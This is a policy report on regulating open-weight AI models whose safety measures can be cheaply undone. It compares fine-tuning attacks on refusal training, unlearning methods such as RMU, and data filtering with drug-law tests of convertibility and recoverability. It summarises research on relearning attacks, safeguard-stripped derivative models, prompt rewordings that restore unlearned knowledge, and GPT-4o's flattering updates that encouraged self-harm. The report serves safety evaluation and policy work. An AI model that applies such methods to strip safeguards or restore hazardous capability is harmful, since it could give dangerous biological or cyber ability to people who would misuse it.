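# Regulating open-weight AI models whose safety measures users can cheaply undo: lessons from drug and chemical control

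## What does it mean for a model's safety to be reversible?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some developers try to remove a dangerous capability before they publish a model, but whoever downloads it can often restore that capability at low cost. Drug and chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since buyers can turn some lawfully sold goods into controlled substances. Their experience suggests what governments can expect from rules for open-weight models.

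Evo 2 shows the problem in practice. It is a model that learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and it can predict the effects of a mutation or generate new sequences. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), because they did not want the published model to help anyone design viruses dangerous to people. They then released the weights. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, took the version with 7 billion weights and trained it further on the genomes of 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, holding back 12 more for testing.

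Further training restored some of the missing knowledge. Median perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a sequence, fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 training genomes, though some of that drop could come from memorising them. On the 12 unseen genomes it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, and the difference from a control model trained further on viruses of bacteria was not statistically significant. A more telling test was whether the model could pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. The published Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The modified model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although its extra training had included no genomes of that virus. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

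Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed had its developers kept viruses in its training data. The share of the lost ability that returned is therefore uncertain. To make that comparison for protein models, they trained models of the same size with and without viral proteins, then gave the filtered models the missing sequences. The filtered models regained almost all the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing time.

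### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. Anyone who has them can adapt the model without repeating that expensive training, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to weights as the part of "openness" that matters most for governance.

To train a language model, software repeatedly gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. One such adjustment, averaged over a batch of examples, is a training step. The first and longest phase, pretraining, covers trillions of tokens and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset. The procedure is the same whether a hospital is adapting a model to its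 medical records or someone is teaching it virology.

Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, draws this distinction. Withholding the data and software limits what outsiders can verify or reproduce, but it hardly limits what they can change, since fine-tuning requires neither. The same freedom accounts for much of the value of open weights, because users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or study its internal workings.

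### Three places where safety can sit

A developer can put safety in filters around the model, in the model's trained behaviour, or in the absence of the dangerous capability.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what users type or what the main model produces and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release but trivial to disable.

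Trained behaviour is harder to remove than a filter, because it is in the weights themselves. The usual example is refusal, where developers train the model after pretraining to decline dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a downloader can train the refusal away by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. A small number of examples is enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and an attacker need not write them, because the safety-trained model will produce them when prompted. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and they warn that standard tests often miss the change.

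If a model lacks a dangerous capability, a downloader can't unlock it by removing safeguards and must teach the model the missing material. The main way to keep a capability out of a model is data filtering, which means leaving material on a dangerous subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological-weapons topics in models with 6.9 billion weights. They used software to search every document for listed keywords and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection. In the strictest version, they discarded all the rest. In a milder one, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The resulting models had little knowledge of the dangerous topics, did no worse on unrelated tests, and withstood over ten times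 as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may only partly remove a capability, however. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the model still scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. A model can also pick up information about a filtered subject from related material. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe how researchers examined the internal activity of Evo 2 without any fine-tuning and found information that helped predict the effects of viral mutations. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with measured effects,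 which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could also draw on dangerous information once it was in the prompt.

Unlearning is harder to classify. It is further training meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge or a capability from a finished model, but the result is often closer to refusal. One technique, circuit breaking, adjusts the model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity, while it processes harmless material as before. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Unrelated examples cannot have taught the model the dangerous subject, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise distinguishes unlearning after pretraining, which attackers can rapidly undo, from data filtering,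 which takes longer to undo.

### Why hosted models differ

Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Users of these hosted models send requests and get answers but never hold the weights. The developer decides whether the filters run, and can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model.

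In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two.

Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and customers have used this service to override safety training. But the developer of a hosted model can respond when it discovers such an attack. The same document puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months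 behind the strongest closed ones. A capability that a company now protects with filters and account checks may therefore be available within a year in an open-weight model without those protections.

### The comparison with drugs

Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant from which illicit manufacturers make methamphetamine. The medicine is useful and lawful, the drug is controlled, and a chemical process leads from one to the other. Open-weight models fit the same scheme:

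| | Drug control | Open-weight models | In the Evo 2 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled form | Methamphetamine | The model with the dangerous capability | A genome model that is competent on human viruses |
| Product on sale | Cold tablets | The model without the capability | Evo 2 as published |
| Conversion step | Chemical synthesis | Restoration: modifying the released model so that the capability returns | Fine-tuning on viral genomes |
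| What conversion takes | Reagents, equipment, skill and time | Restoration cost: data, computing, skill and time | 110 genomes, four specialised chips and a trained team |

The comparison assumes that lawmakers have already decided which capabilities to control, as drug schedules do for substances. It also covers two different situations. A cold tablet contains no methamphetamine, so someone who wants the drug has to make it from the tablet's ingredients. A crush-resistant opioid pill already contains the full dose, and an abuser only has to get it out. A model with filtered training data is more like the cold tablet, while a model that refuses requests or has gone through unlearning is usually more like the pill. Drug law has a separate test for each. The convertibility test is whether someone can readily turn a substance into a controlled one, and the recoverability test is whether someone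 can extract a controlled substance by readily available means.

Legislators and regulators have taken three main approaches to such products. Precursor scheduling regulates the chemicals used to make a controlled substance, for instance by requiring sellers to register, keep records and report suspicious orders. Analogue laws treat an unscheduled substance as controlled because it resembles a scheduled one. Tamper-resistance requirements push manufacturers to design products that withstand attempts to crush, dissolve or otherwise tamper with them.

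### Which model should a regulator test?

A regulator who tested Evo 2 as published would correctly find that it predicts human viruses poorly, but would learn little about the model that Black and colleagues had at the end of their experiment. Developers have an interest in the first result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that some developers have cited data filtering to justify releasing weights.

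*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) rejects the view, held by some people, that safety rules for open-weight models are pointless because criminals will use a different model from the one tested. In August 2026, MacCarthy was criticising the US government's voluntary review programme, which apparently left open-weight models out. MacCarthy argues that users can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that nobody takes this as a reason to build closed models without safeguards. This is a good argument for reviewing open-weight models, but it does not settle which version of the model the reviewers should examine.

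Tse and colleagues would assess the modified model, measuring the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. OpenAI took a similar position when it released gpt-oss, writing in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover the ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for biology and hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer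 had reported such a test before release.

The result of such a test depends on the attacker it simulates. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. But a professional team can publish its derivative model (one made by modifying another model's weights) for ordinary users to download. A regulator might therefore approve a release because a skilled developer with one machine could not restore it, yet ordinary users could be running a restored version soon after a better-equipped team published one.

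## How cheaply can unlearning be undone?

A regulator who judges a model by what users can turn it into needs to know how much work the conversion takes. Researchers have measured this many times for unlearning, which developers can apply to a model that has already learned a dangerous subject. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning usually restore most of the test score that the model lost through unlearning, and the training text does not have to concern the dangerous subject.

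### How unlearning works

Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. A company can delete a person's record from its files, but a model trained on that record may still reproduce it. Ideally, unlearning would make the model indistinguishable from one trained without the record. Retraining from scratch achieves this but costs far too much for a large model, so researchers looked for cheaper approximations. They later used these methods to try to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects.

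Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set represents everything the model should still do well. The developer fine-tunes the model on both, aiming to make it perform worse on the forget set and leave its performance on the retain set unchanged.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights to make the forget set less probable, and it can easily damage the whole model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that damages the model more slowly.

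Other methods act on the model's internal representations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, and the next layer works from that list. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that most later studies use for comparison, trains some of the layers to produce useless numbers whenever the text touches the forget set. It does so by minimising this quantity:

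loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) is the model's current representation of token t, h₀(t) is the original model's representation of it, and u is a random direction. The number c sets the size of the random target, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes representations of hazardous text towards noise, and the second keeps all other representations where they were. The resulting model often produces gibberish when asked about a hazardous subject. Circuit breaking works on the same principle, but it pushes the representation of unwanted material to be at right angles to the original, whereas RMU pushes it towards random noise.

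These methods reward any change that produces the required output or representation, and a small disruption is often enough. None of them finds the knowledge in the weights and deletes it. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods of this kind rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test will reveal any remaining knowledge. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, describe the aim of their own method more modestly as "output suppression", meaning that the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. They report that fine-tuning still weakens the effect.

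### What the standard test measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that test a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects without publishing the dangerous material. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and at least two experts checked each one. The paper describes 4,157 questions, while the public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). A model that guesses scores about 25%.

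Li and colleagues also introduced the unlearning method that became known as RMU. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though its scores on the related subjects of virology and computer security fell much more. Li and colleagues intended the method for hosted models and acknowledged that it does not prevent relearning in open models.

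A WMDP score is direct evidence of a model's knowledge but only indirect evidence of the harm it could do. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Their outline of a chemical attack includes buying materials without attracting attention, purifying the product and transporting it, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the ability to do those things. They also tested models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge, but the check compared only sets of questions and didn't test practical ability.

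The score can also misrepresent what a model is like to use. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that a model treated with RMU gave only 40% of its answers in the required format. About 40% of those answers were correct, against about 30% overall, so part of the model's apparent ignorance was a failure to follow the format. The score can also make a model look more usable than it is. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that some of their prompts brought back most of the correct choices from a model that still could not hold a sensible conversation.

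### Recovery from a few examples

Researchers measure restoration with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and count the training steps, examples or tokens needed for its score to return. In an early study from 2024, Łucki and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, NPO or ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous biology. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

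| Protection | Score with protection in place | After 5 examples from the forget set | After 10 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The harmless examples came from the retain set, which by design excludes the knowledge under test, yet ten of them undid RMU about as much as five examples on the forbidden subject did. The models lost little general knowledge. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three protections failed completely. In another experiment on the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues left every weight unchanged and still reached 64.7%, so the model must still have contained the knowledge. RMU, the specialised method, was also undone more completely than plain refusal training.

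Later work has qualified the finding about harmless text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few examples on or near the forgotten subject fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant examples did not. The two studies tested different unlearning methods and may also define "unrelated" differently. The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used were harmless but came from a collection of biology papers.

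How much a test reveals depends on what the tester may do to the model. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods using only prompts, as a customer of a hosted model would. A simple rewording brought one method's biology score back to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. RMU withstood every prompt they tried. That result is useful for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, but nearly irrelevant for an open-weight model, because training on ten examples undoes RMU.

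By 2026, fine-tuning had consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, according to a research review by Casper and colleagues. Developers of sturdier methods often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers test those methods, according to the same review, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and models treated with the longer-lasting ones tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

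That loss can make a failed unlearning method seem to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Versions that had lost the hazardous knowledge but kept their other abilities recovered it readily, and the one treated with RMU regained about 27 percentage points. Some versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had left them unable to do much of anything. A developer who reports resistance to fine-tuning therefore needs to show that the model still works.

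Newer methods can still be partly undone. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that outperformed older ones at forgetting, but a single pass of training on the forget set reversed some of that forgetting. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed recovery compared with gradient ascent and NPO, but did not match a model retrained without the material.

### Does the information leave the weights?

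Quick recovery alone does not prove that a model kept the knowledge after unlearning. If its virology score rises after fine-tuning on virology papers, it may have learned virology from those papers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to distinguish retained knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

They define removal strictly, using questions that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the other year been correct. In information theory, this is written I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. If it holds, even a perfect reading of the new weights would give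 no clue to the answer.

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The fine-tuning data contains no information about the test questions, so if the model answers them correctly, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

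Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tried to remove facts using RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent, then fine-tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In every case where the model had learned the facts in pretraining and kept its other abilities, its score returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when it heavily damaged the rest of the model, fine-tuning often brought the facts back.

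The 88% figure compares total scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64%, a model that guesses at random already reaches 39% of that score. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the methods had erased most of the information.

Deeb and Roger found one exception. They invented people with random birthdays, taught the model those birthdays by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. After two of the three methods, recovery stayed below 35%, close to chance. Facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. TOFU, a popular test of unlearning, uses invented authors whose details researchers add by fine-tuning, so its results may make a method look more durable than it would be against dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

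The test is also limited to separate facts. It doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with others. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not expose the rest. The test can therefore show that information stayed in the weights, but not that it was removed.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the hidden knowledge returns so easily. A model's representations could vary in thousands of directions, but most of the variation runs along a few that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly shifts the representations along these few. Fine-tuning on similar text pushes them back the same way, often reversing more than 90% of the shift. In their simplified mathematical model, the share that returns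 along direction k after T steps is

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−b·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and b is a constant. A direction with 100 times the variance of another therefore recovers in a hundredth of the steps.

Using Deeb and Roger's design, Xiao and colleagues found that RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP biology score from 64.0% to 26.7%, but that fine-tuning then raised it to 49.8%. They then built a method that concentrates on the less-used directions. Combined with two existing techniques, it kept the score after fine-tuning to 26.4%, close to chance, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This would be a marked improvement if outside tests confirm it, but the review by Casper and colleagues gives reason to wait for those tests.

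### What restoration costs

Restoration takes data, computing, skill and time, and studies usually report only part of this.

The data needed to undo unlearning can be very easy to find. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower the WMDP cybersecurity score of a model with 14 billion weights from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on retain-set text alone brought it back to 55.2%. Having the forgotten material as well can make a large difference. In a TOFU experiment on a smaller model, they scored how readily it reproduced the forgotten text, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.05 after unlearning, 0.12 after fine-tuning on the retain set, 0.14 after fine-tuning on the forget set and 0.76 after fine-tuning on both. Harmless text would not be enough to restore a model whose training data had been filtered. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle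 the need for suitable data is.

Computing is easier to estimate. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 1 million tokens, or around 750,000 words, therefore takes

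6 × 7,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in seven minutes. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take that chip about 27 years. The ten examples in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues came to at most about 30,000 tokens, counting repeats, and training on them would take the chip less than 15 seconds.

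Undoing unlearning takes more computation in larger models. With a trillion weights, all used for every token, the same million tokens would take about 17 hours of that chip's work, and the user would need many chips at once just to hold the model in memory. Most published experiments use far smaller models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still ran its WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B and an even smaller model, Phi-1.5B. The results for small models are consistent, but it is less certain how readily unlearned knowledge returns in the largest open-weight models.

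These experiments are least informative about how much skill it takes to undo unlearning. Machine-learning researchers carried them out, and none of the studies tested how far beginners would get. The choice of settings also matters. Deeb and Roger tried a range of settings for each model and reported the best result. They needed a wider search for a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but then recovered as much as they could from an unprotected model. The number of steps in the successful run therefore understates the work, because it leaves out the failed attempts. However, once someone publishes a restored model, other users need only download it.

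The time needed depends largely on the other three. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Preparing the data and finding working settings could easily take longer than the training, but the studies rarely record that time.

### Altered models in circulation

People outside laboratories alter models and share the results. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have been altered to disable safeguards, but they give no exact figure. They also don't separate models that have only stopped refusing requests from models that have regained unlearned knowledge, so the number shows how common tampering is in general, not how many models have had capabilities restored. It also doesn't show how many people use these models, or for what.

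Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and they report that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules. Any count based on uploaders' descriptions will therefore miss altered models whose uploaders don't mention the change, as well as all copies shared privately.

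## When does drug law treat a product as what it can be turned into?

Training Zephyr-7B on ten harmless examples restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that researchers had tried to remove. A regulator could classify such a model by its capabilities at release or by its capabilities after that training. Negotiators of drug treaties have faced a similar choice for about a century. They control some substances because chemists can convert them into drugs, and they relax controls on some medicines because the drug in them is hard to extract.

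### Substances that chemists can turn into drugs

Three treaties form the basis of international drug control. The oldest, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), covers opium, cocaine, cannabis and drugs with similar effects. Its main controls apply to substances listed in Schedule I or Schedule II. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a substance and makes a recommendation, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on it. According to *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN's drug office, UNODC, the Commission can reject WHO's recommendation under this treaty but cannot list a substance without one.

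Under Article 3, WHO can recommend controlling a substance if people are liable to abuse it as they abuse drugs already on the list, with similar ill effects, or if it is "convertible into a drug". The second ground doesn't depend on the substance's own effects, so a compound that nobody would take for pleasure can go on Schedule I. Its makers and traders then need licences and may supply it only for medical and scientific purposes.

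The treaty doesn't define "convertible" or qualify it with "readily". A chemist can turn many substances into a drug given enough steps, so WHO and the Commission have to judge how short and practical the route must be to count.

The treaty's definition of coca leaf follows the same reasoning. It excludes a leaf only if all the cocaine, ecgonine and related alkaloids have been removed. Chemists can make cocaine from ecgonine, so a leaf without cocaine is still controlled if it contains ecgonine.

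### Medicines that hold a drug

Under the 1961 treaty, a "preparation" is any mixture that contains a drug, and by default it falls under the same controls as that drug. The Commission can move it to Schedule III, where the controls are lighter, if WHO finds that people are not liable to abuse it, that it cannot produce ill effects, and that the drug in it is "not readily recoverable". A medicine that is harmless as sold therefore does not qualify if buyers can easily extract the drug. Manufacturers of Schedule III preparations still need licences, but traders do not need a government authorisation for each import or export.

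Another clause covers drugs that industry uses for non-medical purposes. Governments may leave these drugs uncontrolled if some method prevents abuse and makes the harmful substance impossible to recover in practice. One such method is denaturing, the kind of treatment that makes industrial alcohol undrinkable.

Halbach, a former WHO official, traced the recoverability test through the earlier treaties in the United Nations' *Bulletin on Narcotics* (1983). The 1912 treaty exempted preparations by concentration alone, if they contained no more than 0.2% morphine or 0.1% cocaine or heroin. In 1925, negotiators added an exemption for preparations whose other ingredients kept users from forming a habit and, in practice, from recovering the drug. But the 1931 treaty did not exempt a drug merely diluted with an inert powder or liquid, because people could easily recover it.

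The 1961 negotiators applied their criteria strictly. Halbach reports that they chose only one preparation for Schedule III from a list of 56 that were exempt under the 1925 rule. It was a powder of opium and ipecacuanha, a root that causes vomiting.

A second treaty, in 1971, extended control to psychotropic substances such as LSD and amphetamines. Under Article 3, a government may exempt a preparation if it carries no more than a negligible risk of abuse and the substance "cannot be recovered by readily applicable means ...". A preparation can therefore still qualify if someone could recover a trace too small to misuse. Governments cannot exempt preparations of Schedule I substances, which are under the strictest controls.

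Each government can grant this exemption for its own territory, without the international vote that the 1961 treaty requires. It must then notify the UN of the product's composition and the controls it has lifted. Manufacturers must still hold licences, keep records and undergo inspection. If another government or WHO later produces evidence against the exemption, WHO assesses the product and the Commission can end the exemption.

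### Why the 1971 treaty has no general convertibility clause

The 1971 treaty nearly had a convertibility test as well. *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), an article in the UN's drug-control journal, compares the draft with the text that 71 states negotiated in Vienna. The draft would have obliged governments to control precursors, defined as substances "readily convertible" into controlled ones. Delegates agreed that controlling these precursors was overwhelmingly complex and dropped the obligation. Under the final treaty, governments need only use their "best endeavours" to supervise such substances where practicable.

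The scope of the two treaties probably explains much of the difference. As Halbach notes, the older treaties dealt with three types of drug, those resembling morphine, cocaine and cannabis, while the 1971 treaty can cover psychoactive substances of any type. If it had required governments to control everything readily convertible into such substances, it would have covered many ordinary industrial chemicals, and each government would have had to work out which ones. When governments returned to the problem in 1988, they listed particular precursors by name.

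A law against releasing any model that is "readily convertible into a dangerous one" would have the same problem. Further training can teach a capable model almost any subject, so the law would cover nearly every useful open-weight model unless legislators limited how much training counts as ready conversion.

### Immediate precursors in the United States

The US Controlled Substances Act lets the government schedule a compound because it can be turned into a controlled drug, but only if the compound is an immediate precursor, one step away from the drug. It must be the main compound that manufacturers use to make the drug and a direct chemical intermediate in making it, and the government must find that controlling it is necessary to limit the drug's manufacture. The government can then place the compound in the same schedule as the drug, or in a less strict one, without showing that anyone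 abuses it.

*Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (1998), a proposed rule from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), gives the example of phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), the main precursor in illicit American methamphetamine production during the 1970s. The government put P2P in Schedule II in 1980 as an immediate precursor. Some traffickers then made their own P2P from phenylacetic acid and acetic anhydride, chemicals one step further back. The narrow definition of "immediate precursor" kept the scheduling rule manageable but left the earlier steps to other forms of control.

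### Exempt mixtures, and what an applicant must show

The United States puts many of the chemicals used to make drugs on separate lists, with lighter duties such as keeping records and reporting transactions. These chemicals also occur in paints, flavourings, dietary supplements and other everyday goods, so DEA needs a way to decide which of those goods to regulate.

A 1988 law exempted all mixtures, and traffickers bought them as an unregulated source of chemicals. Under a law that took effect in 1994, a mixture containing a listed chemical is exempt only if the DEA exempts it by regulation. To do so, the agency must find that the mixture "cannot be easily used" to make a controlled substance illicitly and that nobody can readily recover the listed chemical from it.

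Both findings are necessary because some mixtures can be used to make drugs without extracting anything from them. The DEA concluded, for instance, that a blend containing more than 35% of certain solvents behaves like the solvent itself, so someone processing cocaine could use the blend as it is.

DEA first planned to judge each product on application. Industry objected that there were too many mixtures to review individually, and the agency withdrew the plan within two months. Its 1998 proposal relied mainly on concentration limits. A mixture at or below the limit for its chemical would be exempt automatically. DEA argued that a test in words would be too subjective and that companies and officials would interpret it inconsistently.

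DEA's proposed limits reflected how each chemical was used in practice. The limit for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine was 2%, partly because police had found material containing as little as 3% to 4% in illicit laboratories. The two chemicals are interchangeable in making methamphetamine, so DEA would add their concentrations together. It proposed no exempt concentration for ergonovine and ergotamine because the hallucinogens made from them are active in microgram doses. Finished paints would be exempt even above the limits because pigments and other ingredients make them useless to traffickers.

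All mixtures stayed exempt while DEA worked out the details. DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures Containing the List I Chemicals Ephedrine, N-Methylephedrine, N-Methylpseudoephedrine* (2003), the rule for ephedrine and related chemicals, took effect in June 2003, nine years after Congress changed the default.

A manufacturer whose product does not qualify automatically can still apply for an exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application* requires the applicant to supply:

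- the complete composition of the mixture, with quantities
- its chemical and physical properties, and how they differ from those of the listed chemical
- an explanation of how it meets both conditions for exemption
- a statement accepting that DEA may end the exemption.

DEA can demand more information before it decides on an exemption, and it takes public comments on the decision. An exemption covers only the manufacturer that applied, even if a competitor sells an identical product. The manufacturer must tell DEA about changes to the formula at least 30 days before selling the new version. DEA can withdraw the exemption if evidence emerges that people are diverting the product to make drugs.

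The products DEA has exempted include a dressing for horses' hooves, a baby cough syrup and laboratory reference liquids with 1 milligram of ephedrine per millilitre. DEA (2023) exempted nine preparations in one rule, so manufacturers do apply for exemptions. For some chemicals, applying is the only way to get one. In a 2025 notice, DEA stated that mixtures of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor, are not exempt at any concentration unless a manufacturer applies and the agency agrees.

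This system puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the formula. The same rule would make sense for AI developers, who know what went into their models. The power to withdraw an exemption would be less useful for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded a model keep their copies.

### Hemp and the total THC rule

Cannabis regulation is the clearest example of a measurement that includes a conversion step. Under the farm law that Congress passed in 2018, cannabis counts as hemp, which is not a controlled substance, if delta-9 THC, its main intoxicant, makes up no more than 0.3% of its dry weight. But the living plant produces mostly THCA, an acid that does not intoxicate until heat turns it into THC, as happens when a user lights the flower to smoke it.

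The conversion has a fixed maximum yield. Heat removes carbon dioxide from each THCA molecule, which reduces its relative mass from about 358.5 to 314.5. Since 314.5 ÷ 358.5 = 0.877, a gram of THCA can produce at most 0.877 grams of THC. The total THC rule uses this figure:

total THC = THC + 0.877 × THCA

Flower with 0.2% THC and 20% THCA therefore contains

0.2 + 0.877 × 20 = 17.74% total THC.

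The same flower is below the limit if a laboratory counts only delta-9 THC, but 59 times over it if it counts total THC. The formula for total THC assumes that all the THCA converts to THC, which ordinary smoking does not achieve, so it gives the most THC a buyer could obtain.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Agriculture adopted a total THC standard in its 2021 hemp rules, but that the statute's definition of hemp still referred only to delta-9 THC. Shops relied on that definition to sell high-THCA flower as hemp.

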